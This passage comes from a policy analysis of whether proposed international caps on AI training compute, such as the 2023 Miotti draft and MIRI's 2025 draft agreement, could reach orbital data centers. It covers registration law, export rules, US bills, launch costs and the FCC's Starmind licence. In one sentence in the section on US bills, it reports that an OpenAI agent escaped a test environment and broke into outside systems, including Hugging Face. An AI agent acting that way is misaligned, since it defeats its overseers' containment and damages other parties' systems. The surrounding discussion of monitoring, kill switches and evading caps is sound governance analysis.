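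These laws have gaps. The Dutch space law originally left out satellites that operators could not steer, so many small satellites needed no Dutch licence. The government made case-by-case arrangements from 2013 and extended the law to unguided satellites in July 2015 (Palkovitz, 2015). More than a third of the participants in UNOOSA's study had no national space law. The share among all states may well be higher, since governments interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part.

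Foreign subsidiaries leave a larger gap. The British Act applies to a company incorporated in Britain but not to a separate company that the same shareholders set up in another country. If the subsidiary has its own staff and control room there, the home state may have no licensing power over it. The home state could still pass a law that reached the parent company, for example by forbidding it to finance or supply certain activities abroad, but ordinary space licensing laws seldom go that far.

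### Re-registration under US export rules

The United States can also use its export rules to stop a satellite from changing registers. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology and some sensitive satellites, count it as an export when an American transfers the "registration, control, or ownership" of a covered satellite to a foreigner, even if the satellite stays in the same orbit. Such a transfer generally needs government approval.

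Most commercial satellites come under the less strict Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, transferring an ordinary satellite's registration, control or ownership counts as an export only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. For satellites built to service or assemble other spacecraft, such a transfer counts as an export whichever foreign country is involved. Matching rules apply when someone outside the United States transfers a satellite that contains enough American technology to fall under the regulations.

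An orbital data center would probably be an ordinary satellite under these rules, unless it carried military equipment. The operator could then move it to the register of Luxembourg or Tonga without making an export of this kind, but a move to a Chinese register would count as one. Neither set of regulations counts launching a satellite as an export, so the rules would not stop an American company from putting its own chips into orbit from an American launch site. They would apply if the company first shipped the chips to a satellite factory or launch site abroad.

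### Does space have flags of convenience?

Shipowners can choose among dozens of flags. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, although few of the owners are based there. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define it. A flag state generally does not have to pay for damage that a private ship causes.

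Lawyers disagree about whether a similar market could develop for satellites. Those who see a danger point out that space law does not require even a genuine link. The convention lets any launching state register the satellite, and a company can influence which states qualify by choosing where to launch and which government or company signs the launch contract. By taking delivery of the satellite in orbit, it can keep its home state from counting as a launching state. The United States sometimes registers objects for which it is not a launching state, and companies would have more choice if other governments did the same. Aoki's finding that states of registry often lack real control resembles a common complaint about flags of convenience at sea.

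Other lawyers reply that a state would be foolish to sell registrations because, as a launching state, it would remain liable for damage even if the owner sold the satellite or went bankrupt. The reluctance of launch states to register foreign satellites suggests that governments take this risk seriously. These lawyers also cite Article VI and national licensing laws, which keep the operator's home state involved whichever state registers the satellite.

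For a compute cap, the argument from liability is the weaker of the two replies. Liability gives a government reason to worry about collisions, falling debris and an operator's insurance, but not about a training run that damages nothing. A government could therefore be strict about safety and still ignore what the chips were computing. It could also cover much of its risk by charging a fee and requiring insurance. If a satellite is delivered in orbit, a state that follows the Dutch example can claim jurisdiction over it and still deny any liability.

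Nationality rules are a better safeguard because they apply wherever a satellite is registered. A British or French company could not escape a cap by registering its satellite elsewhere if its home state had written the cap into its licences. The rules would be much less effective against investors who set up a new company in a state outside the cap agreement. If that state had joined the Outer Space Treaty, it would be responsible for the company under Article VI, but it would have no duty to enforce a cap it had never accepted.

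So far, no state has built a business in satellite registration like Liberia's or Panama's in shipping. Tonga rented out positions in orbit, and the disputes over New Skies and Inmarsat arose because governments did not want to be the state of registry. This is some evidence that liability discourages states from competing to register satellites. But few operators have had much reason to look for a lenient registry, because most depend on radio licences and customers in large markets and must satisfy the regulators there anyway.

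Restricting access to those markets may work better than relying on the register. Masson-Zwaan and Martinez propose in *The need to improve registration practices* that states require commercial satellites to be on the register of the relevant launching state before their operators may serve the national market. A government could make compliance with a compute cap another condition. An operator that sold computing to customers in that country would then have to comply wherever it was incorporated. The condition would have less effect on a company that trained a model in orbit for its own use, or sold it only in countries without the condition.

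## Proposals to limit AI training compute, 2023 to 2026

No international cap on AI training compute is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would set one, but no state has joined any of them. The wording of each draft determines which training runs a member state would have to stop, and therefore whether the cap would apply to training on satellites.

### Caps and thresholds

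Some laws already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California used the same figure in a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging on rules of this kind.

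A developer that carries out the duties attached to these figures may train a model of any size, whereas a compute cap forbids any training run above it, however careful the developer is. Two draft agreements, from 2023 and 2025, would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit behind the 2025 draft, says about 30 models had passed the EU figure by 2025, starting with GPT-4 (MIRI's *Summary* (2026)). Either draft would have forbidden training any of them.

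### The 2023 draft treaty

In October 2023 the policy paper *Taking control* urged the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national compute caps immediately, though neither country adopted one. Under its plan, the first country to adopt a cap would draft a treaty, which most of the leading AI powers would sign within twelve months of the AI safety summit Britain held that November. The paper also proposed a "kill switch", meaning that a government could quickly contact developers or data center operators and tell them to stop a training run.

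*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), published in November, contains a draft treaty that Akash Wasil helped to write. The draft's cap, called the Moratorium Threshold, starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would also have to regulate developers above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, for example by requiring risk assessments and outside audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the draft's figure as 10²¹ FLOP, which is the threshold for regulation rather than the cap.

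The ban covers more than training. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. Read literally, the ban would make it illegal to keep a copy of GPT-4. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic for large-scale training. A developer could argue that those operations do not count towards the cap.

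The draft leaves most of its institutions to be created later. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which the drafters expected to fall as algorithms improved. They would also negotiate over an international agency to verify compliance. Until that agency existed, information would come mainly from each state's own report on its "large concentrations of advanced hardware". The draft does not specify how many chips count as large. Each state would also have to test emergency plans for halting a training run, and to tell the UN Security Council about suspected development of highly dangerous AI.

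The draft contains no penalties, gives inspectors no right of entry and has no rules for non-parties. It would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, so two states without any AI industry could bring it into force.

### The 2025 agreement proposed by MIRI

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a far more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Scher and colleagues presented the proposal again in conference proceedings in July 2026, with the same main limits. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join.

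| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft sets a separate limit for older models because anyone can download the weights of many large models and train them further. It counts either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or their total number in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not help a developer stay under the cap.

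An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it from day to day. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and each member would have a veto. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The technical body could also allow training runs above the limits for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

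Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

States would also have to declare every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and eight of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the speed assumed in the first section's example, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, they would take about five years to reach the cap. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected at more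 than 25 gigabits per second, or "networked to perform workloads together". A cluster can also exceed the threshold if its total memory is large enough.

Within 120 days, each state would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

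Monitoring at the declared facilities would be continuous. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check the declarations. Chips that inspectors could not verify would have to stay off. If a state suspected a hidden site, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

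Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access for now, because chip owners could probably defeat today's methods of remote monitoring. They estimate that secure monitoring hardware is two to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that international compute proposals depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how much compute a training run used.

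### How the MIRI draft treats non-parties

Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. Companies in a non-party could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centers, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. Members would share intelligence about suspicious activity in non-parties, but would not have to spy on them.

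If a non-party appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could seize the chips, sabotage the project by hacking or attack the data center. The draft presumes that any unauthorized training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP could justify an attack.

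Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but their agreement would not bind the attacked state. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article concerns armed attacks, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. It would then face the same measures as any other non-party.

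### Which training runs the drafts cover

The 2023 draft contains little on where or to whom it applies. Its central ban has no geographical wording. The phrase "within their borders" appears in a clause on outside investigators, and "under said State Party's jurisdiction" appears in a clause on regulating developers whose activities could threaten security. The draft does not mention a state's nationals.

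MIRI's draft relies mainly on jurisdiction, which it does not define. Each member must prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The ban on training above the limits and the duty to report smaller runs both apply to any entity within a member's jurisdiction. Members must also declare large clusters "within their jurisdiction". This draft has no rule based on nationality either.

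Its inspection rules assume data centers on land. For example, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The commentary considers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and recommends that each state stop the part it can reach. But this recommendation concerns a clause on forbidden research, not training runs.

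MIRI's document uses the wider phrase "jurisdiction or control" only when quoting the Chemical Weapons Convention on where members may request inspections. That convention also requires each member to apply its criminal law to what its nationals do anywhere in the world. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans most nuclear tests at any place under a member's jurisdiction or control, expressly including outer space.

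Neither draft agreement on AI mentions computing in space. The commentary on MIRI's draft cites the Outer Space Treaty, but only as a precedent for the clauses on amendment and withdrawal. The draft itself describes the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth" as a threat to all members.

### The case for a cap

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that one built with current methods could cause human extinction. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at about 10 percent, a risk that no government would accept from a nuclear power station. A halt would also give governments time to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI in biological weapons, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support a halt.

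Some proposals use a limit on compute as a substitute for a limit on what a model can do, because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit.

### Objections and replies

A fixed cap would become weaker as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. In about two and a half years, a single H100-equivalent could do the training that takes 16 now.

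Miotti's draft would deal with this by lowering the cap. But inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters and eventually monitor home computers. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. Such a ban demands much more than a limit on data centers and is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they accept that a few of them with ordinary computers might find a new approach. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

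Critics also point out that a cap on training does not limit how much computation a model does for each answer, and more computation lets it solve harder problems. Scher and colleagues reply that preventing the creation of a dangerous model is easier than monitoring its use, so states should act early. In August 2025 they judged it not obvious that using existing models would substantially speed up the development of superintelligence. This part of their reply is now much weaker, because by late 2026 AI models were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. A cap agreement made today would probably have to control inference as well, which they expected to require more intrusive monitoring.

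Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. The 1,000 chips in the first section's example would fit into 63 clusters of at most 16 chips each, although slow connections between the sites would delay the run. Under MIRI's definition, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would still be illegal, but it could be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. To find small clusters, they rely heavily on sales records, informers and undercover operations. They would also ban research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

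Some states will probably refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else through their influence and their control of the chip supply. That control is already imperfect, since Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they use as a model, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built by a non-party could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so an AI agreement would have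 to do better than that treaty.

### US bills and calls for a slower pace

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They propose building toward it with smaller steps, such as having the United States and China set up hotlines and give each other advance notice of large training runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described international compute proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

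In July 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident added to the pressure for new laws in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the incident and several bills from the same month, including one by Senator Mark Warner that would set up a framework for testing the most advanced models before release.

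Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's opening refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", a phrase that concerns Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade and does not depend on where the chips are.

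The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced the same day, is closer to the kill switch proposed in 2023. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

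Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

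People in the industry have also called for a slower pace. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

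In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

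The bills' sponsors and press reports describe audits, tests, approvals and shutdown orders, but no compute cap and no rules for data centers in orbit. Amodei's main proposals don't include a cap either. They would let a government block training runs based on their risks, and their waiting period limits time rather than computation. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap, because a regulator might limit training compute to slow the growth of capabilities. The bills may also use a FLOP figure to define which developers they cover, as California's law does, but exceeding that figure would trigger duties rather than be prohibited.

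## Orbital data centers and their licences, 2025 to 2026

On 25 November 2026, while Congress was still working on its AI bills, the FCC gave SpaceX permission to put up to one million computing satellites into orbit. Hardly any of this hardware exists yet. Before the decision, companies had launched only small test systems, and the plans for larger ones depend on much cheaper rockets.

### What companies have launched and what they plan

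The American start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite from Florida in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100 on board. The company used the chip to run a small Google model and to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. Training in orbit has already happened, but on a very small scale. At the speed assumed in the first section, a single H100 running for a year would do about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1 percent of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

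China's Three-Body Computing Constellation is larger. Its first 12 satellites launched from Jiuquan in May 2025. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government, leads the project and plans about 2,800 satellites. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI, reports that the constellation has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. The developers advertise 744 trillion operations per second for each satellite. If that figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100 can reach 1,979 trillion operations per second, all 12 satellites together match fewer than five H100s.

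The other projects exist only as designs, prototypes or licence applications.

| Project | Company and state | Stage | Number of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | SpaceX, United States | FCC authorization in November 2026 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud's constellation | Starcloud, United States | Application to the FCC | Up to 88,000 |
| Project Sunrise | Blue Origin, United States | Application to the FCC | Up to 51,600 |
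| Suncatcher | Google, United States | Announced in November 2025, prototypes due by early 2027 | 2 prototypes |

The Secure World Foundation, a space policy think tank, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers (cited in Smith 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Five are American and need the FCC's approval for their radio frequencies. By late November, only SpaceX had it.

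Unlike its rivals, SpaceX also owns an AI developer, xAI, which it acquired before Forethought's study appeared. It could build the satellites, launch them on its own rockets and use them to train its own models, so restricting its access to customers would do little to stop a training run.

### The cost of computing in orbit

The main attraction of orbit is electricity. Some orbits follow the line between day and night, so a satellite there is almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The operator also avoids waiting for a grid connection, which can take years.

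Forethought compared the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit. It assumed the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place.

| Location and assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, with a grid connection | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
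| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Orbital and ground-based data centers would cost about the same at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, but Forethought estimated that launches then cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram. The cheaper orbital cases also assume equipment that is 17 percent lighter at $100 and 54 percent lighter at $50. If engineers could not save that weight, launch prices would have to fall further.

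Only SpaceX's Starship rocket seems likely to bring prices down that far within a few years. Forethought calculates that launches would cost about $93 per kilogram if SpaceX could fly both stages of each Starship ten times. By early 2026 the company had reused a booster but had not recovered an upper stage intact.

Cooling is less of an obstacle than many people assume. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate heat from large panels. Forethought expects these panels to make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, less than cooling costs on the ground. That estimate relies on lightweight panels that nobody has yet deployed at the necessary size.

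Repairs are a bigger problem. On the ground, technicians replace failed chips, but a chip that fails in orbit cannot be replaced, and the panels and radiators built to serve it go to waste. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, which would leave about 62 percent after five years. The true rate is uncertain because no one has run a large group of modern AI chips in orbit for that long. For their Suncatcher design study, Google's engineers tested one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to show errors only at almost three times the radiation dose they expected over five years. This suggests that radiation need not ruin the chips quickly, but the test did not cover ordinary mechanical and electrical failures.

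Other estimates are less favourable to orbit. Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, published an online calculator whose baseline in early 2026 put a one-gigawatt orbital data center at about $42 billion, almost three times the cost of one on the ground. His totals exclude chips. Forethought's figure for a grid-connected data center, also without chips, is $12 billion, close to McCalip's figure for the ground. The two mainly disagree about the cost of building and launching the satellites. Google's study is more cautious than Forethought about timing. It projects that launch prices will reach $200 per kilogram around the mid-2030s, while Forethought thinks orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule.

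Forethought concludes that orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, but could receive much of the new capacity built in the following decade. This assumes that AI does not transform the economy in the meantime. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 put roughly 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

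For a compute cap, the size of the largest group of chips that one operator can use together matters more than the share of the world's computing in orbit. Cost parity also matters less, because a company that wanted to escape a cap might pay several times the normal price for computing that its government could not easily inspect.

### Why inference suits separate satellites better than training

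Forethought expects orbital data centers to do mostly inference, at least at first, because the links between satellites are slow compared with the cables inside a data center.

A finished model fits on one satellite. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of six H100s. A satellite with 70 H100s could run 11 copies, each serving different users. The copies don't need to communicate with one another, and a long answer is only a few kilobytes of text. If one satellite fails, the others keep working.

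Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips, which must keep their weights in sync. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups then combine their results and update the weights before starting the next step.

Suppose 32,000 H100s train the 405-billion-weight model and process 16 million tokens, or pieces of words, in each step. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so one step needs:

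6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, this takes about three seconds. At two bytes each, the changes to the weights total 810 gigabytes. A laser link of 100 gigabits per second, the speed advertised for the Three-Body satellites, would take 65 seconds to send them once. The standard way of combining results requires each satellite to send about twice that amount, so the chips would compute for about three seconds and then wait for more than two minutes.

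Engineers have two main ways around this. One is to fly the satellites very close together, because short laser links can carry much more data. Google's Suncatcher study describes a cluster of 81 satellites two kilometres across, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. In a laboratory, its engineers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, and they think links of about 10 terabits per second are possible. At that speed, the exchange would take a little over a second. Keeping dozens of satellites in tight formation for years would be hard, and nobody has tried it.

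The other solution is to exchange results less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the satellites in the example would compute for 25 minutes and then communicate for about two minutes. But DeepMind's first tests used eight groups and small models, and the trained model tends to get worse as the number of groups grows. Each group also has to hold the whole model in memory, which takes about 16 bytes per weight during training. Here that is 6.5 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of 70 H100s, though newer chips have enough.

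Slow links make large training runs in orbit inefficient, but better training methods could remove much of the problem without any change to the satellites. According to the FCC's notice on SpaceX's application, Starmind's optical links will carry traffic within the network and to Starlink satellites. That arrangement is well suited to sending answers to users, but it does not rule out training.

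### How many satellites a training run needs

Suppose a satellite supplies 100 kilowatts to its computers and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and some cooling. The satellite can then carry about 70 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days requires:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.29 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, that is about 32,000 chips, or 460 satellites.

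An operator would now probably choose newer chips. Nvidia lists about 14 kilowatts for a server with eight B300s, so 100 kilowatts would run seven servers, or 56 chips. Measured by peak speed, that is about 127 H100-equivalents. The number of satellites depends on what share of their peak speed the chips reach. The table uses 40 percent, as in the H100 example, and 18 percent, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* found on B300s with restarts included.

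| | 70 H100s per satellite | 56 B300s at 40% of peak | 56 B300s at 18% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 460 | 255 | 570 |
| Satellites for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Days for one satellite to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 413 | 230 | 510 |

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 2,300 of the H100 satellites 90 days. No company is close to having that many, and the satellites would need much better links than today's satellites have. Training the largest models in orbit is therefore unlikely in the next few years.

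A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier to exceed. A single satellite could exceed it in 8 to 17 months if it ran without a break, using only the cables on board. Even with some failures, it could do so well within a five-year life.

Launch would not be expensive either. Forethought's slow scenario implies about 41 tonnes per megawatt if each Starship carries 150 tonnes, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh about four tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching five of them, or about 20 tonnes, would cost roughly $30 million. Launching the 460 satellites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or almost 1,900 tonnes, would cost $2.8 billion. SpaceX was more optimistic about weight in its application, at 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, which would cut these launch costs by about three-quarters.

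MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A satellite with 70 H100s has more than four times the threshold, and one with 56 B300s has about eight times. Even a 25-kilowatt satellite could exceed it. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, so an operator could not avoid a declaration by dividing them among smaller satellites.

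A 100-kilowatt orbital data center would be hard to hide because it would need almost 300 square metres of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. Another government could use telescopes or radar to estimate the size of the panels, and from that the most power the chips could use, but it could not tell whether the chips were training a model or running one.

If each Starmind satellite had 70 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, the full constellation would have 70 million, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of 15 million for all the AI chips in the world. The first 100,000 satellites would have 7 million.

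### The FCC's order on Starmind

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for filing five days later. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres. On 25 November, the FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). SpaceX had asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, and the FCC approved six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres.

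The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for the two orbital bands below 600 kilometres, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The other four bands start at 686 kilometres or higher, where a dead satellite stays up much longer. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its licence modified before it can use them. The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX has asked for the option of moving some of its satellites into other orbits around the Earth or the Sun, and the FCC has not yet decided.

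The radio licence lets SpaceX use two frequency ranges, 18.8–19.3 GHz to transmit to the ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz to receive, but only to track and command satellites as a backup or in an emergency. Ordinary data will travel by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that the company must coordinate with other satellite operators and stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. SpaceX has no protection against interference from those operators.

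SpaceX also has to meet four deadlines:

| Date | Satellites that must be operating |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | The full constellation |

These intervals match the ITU's milestones for large constellations. The schedule is lenient at first, but between 2035 and 2038 SpaceX would have to add about 365 satellites a day. The full million would be about 35 times the number of satellites ever launched into orbit as of November 2026. The company may never build most of them, so the authorization is poor evidence of how much computing will be in orbit in 2040.

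The 15-year licence starts when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. Twice a year, the company must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often its operators acted to avoid a close approach.

Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, raising concerns about interference, collisions, debris and the night sky. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. If Congress enacted a compute cap, an operator might argue that it did not apply in orbit. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, so a law that did not mention satellites might be litigated for years.

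The conditions that GeekRadar, CircleID, EconoTimes and Smith describe do not cover the computing itself. They do not limit the number of chips, require reports of training runs or require that anyone be able to switch the chips off. The backup radio link would let SpaceX send commands to a satellite whose lasers had failed, but it is meant to keep the spacecraft under the company's control.

The FCC did count the computing as a benefit in its decision, saying the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote on X that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence", the technology that MIRI's draft agreement is meant to prevent.

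### Activities that no American agency clearly licenses

American law divides supervision of private spaceflight among agencies by activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio transmissions, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that take pictures of the Earth. No agency has general authority over what a company does in orbit. This caused little difficulty for years because almost every commercial satellite either relayed signals or took pictures.

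A new kind of activity can fall outside the responsibilities of all these agencies. On 9 July 2026, in its *Order and Authorization* (2026) for the Californian company Reflect Orbital, the FCC allowed a test satellite with a large mirror to reflect sunlight onto parts of the Earth at night. More than 1,800 people and organizations had commented on it. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers*, reports that the decision left no agency responsible for light pollution. The FCC had licensed the satellite's radio, although the satellite's main purpose was to shine light.

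Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* notes that activities like orbital computing raise questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond satellites that mainly use radio. The agency's recent reforms suggest that it does not want a wider role. A statement the FCC published with its new satellite rules in July 2026 praised them for keeping licensing focused on "spectrum management, harmful interference, national security, and orbital debris". Of these subjects, national security comes closest to covering a compute cap. The FCC might use it to refuse a constellation controlled by a hostile government, but limiting training runs would go much further.

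Lasers could weaken even the FCC's existing role, since the agency does not license optical links. Starmind needs a radio licence because of its backup system. A company willing to go without a radio backup could send all its commands by laser through another operator's network, and might then need no radio licence for the satellite. This would be risky, because the company could not control the satellite if its laser broke. The company would also still need permission to launch.

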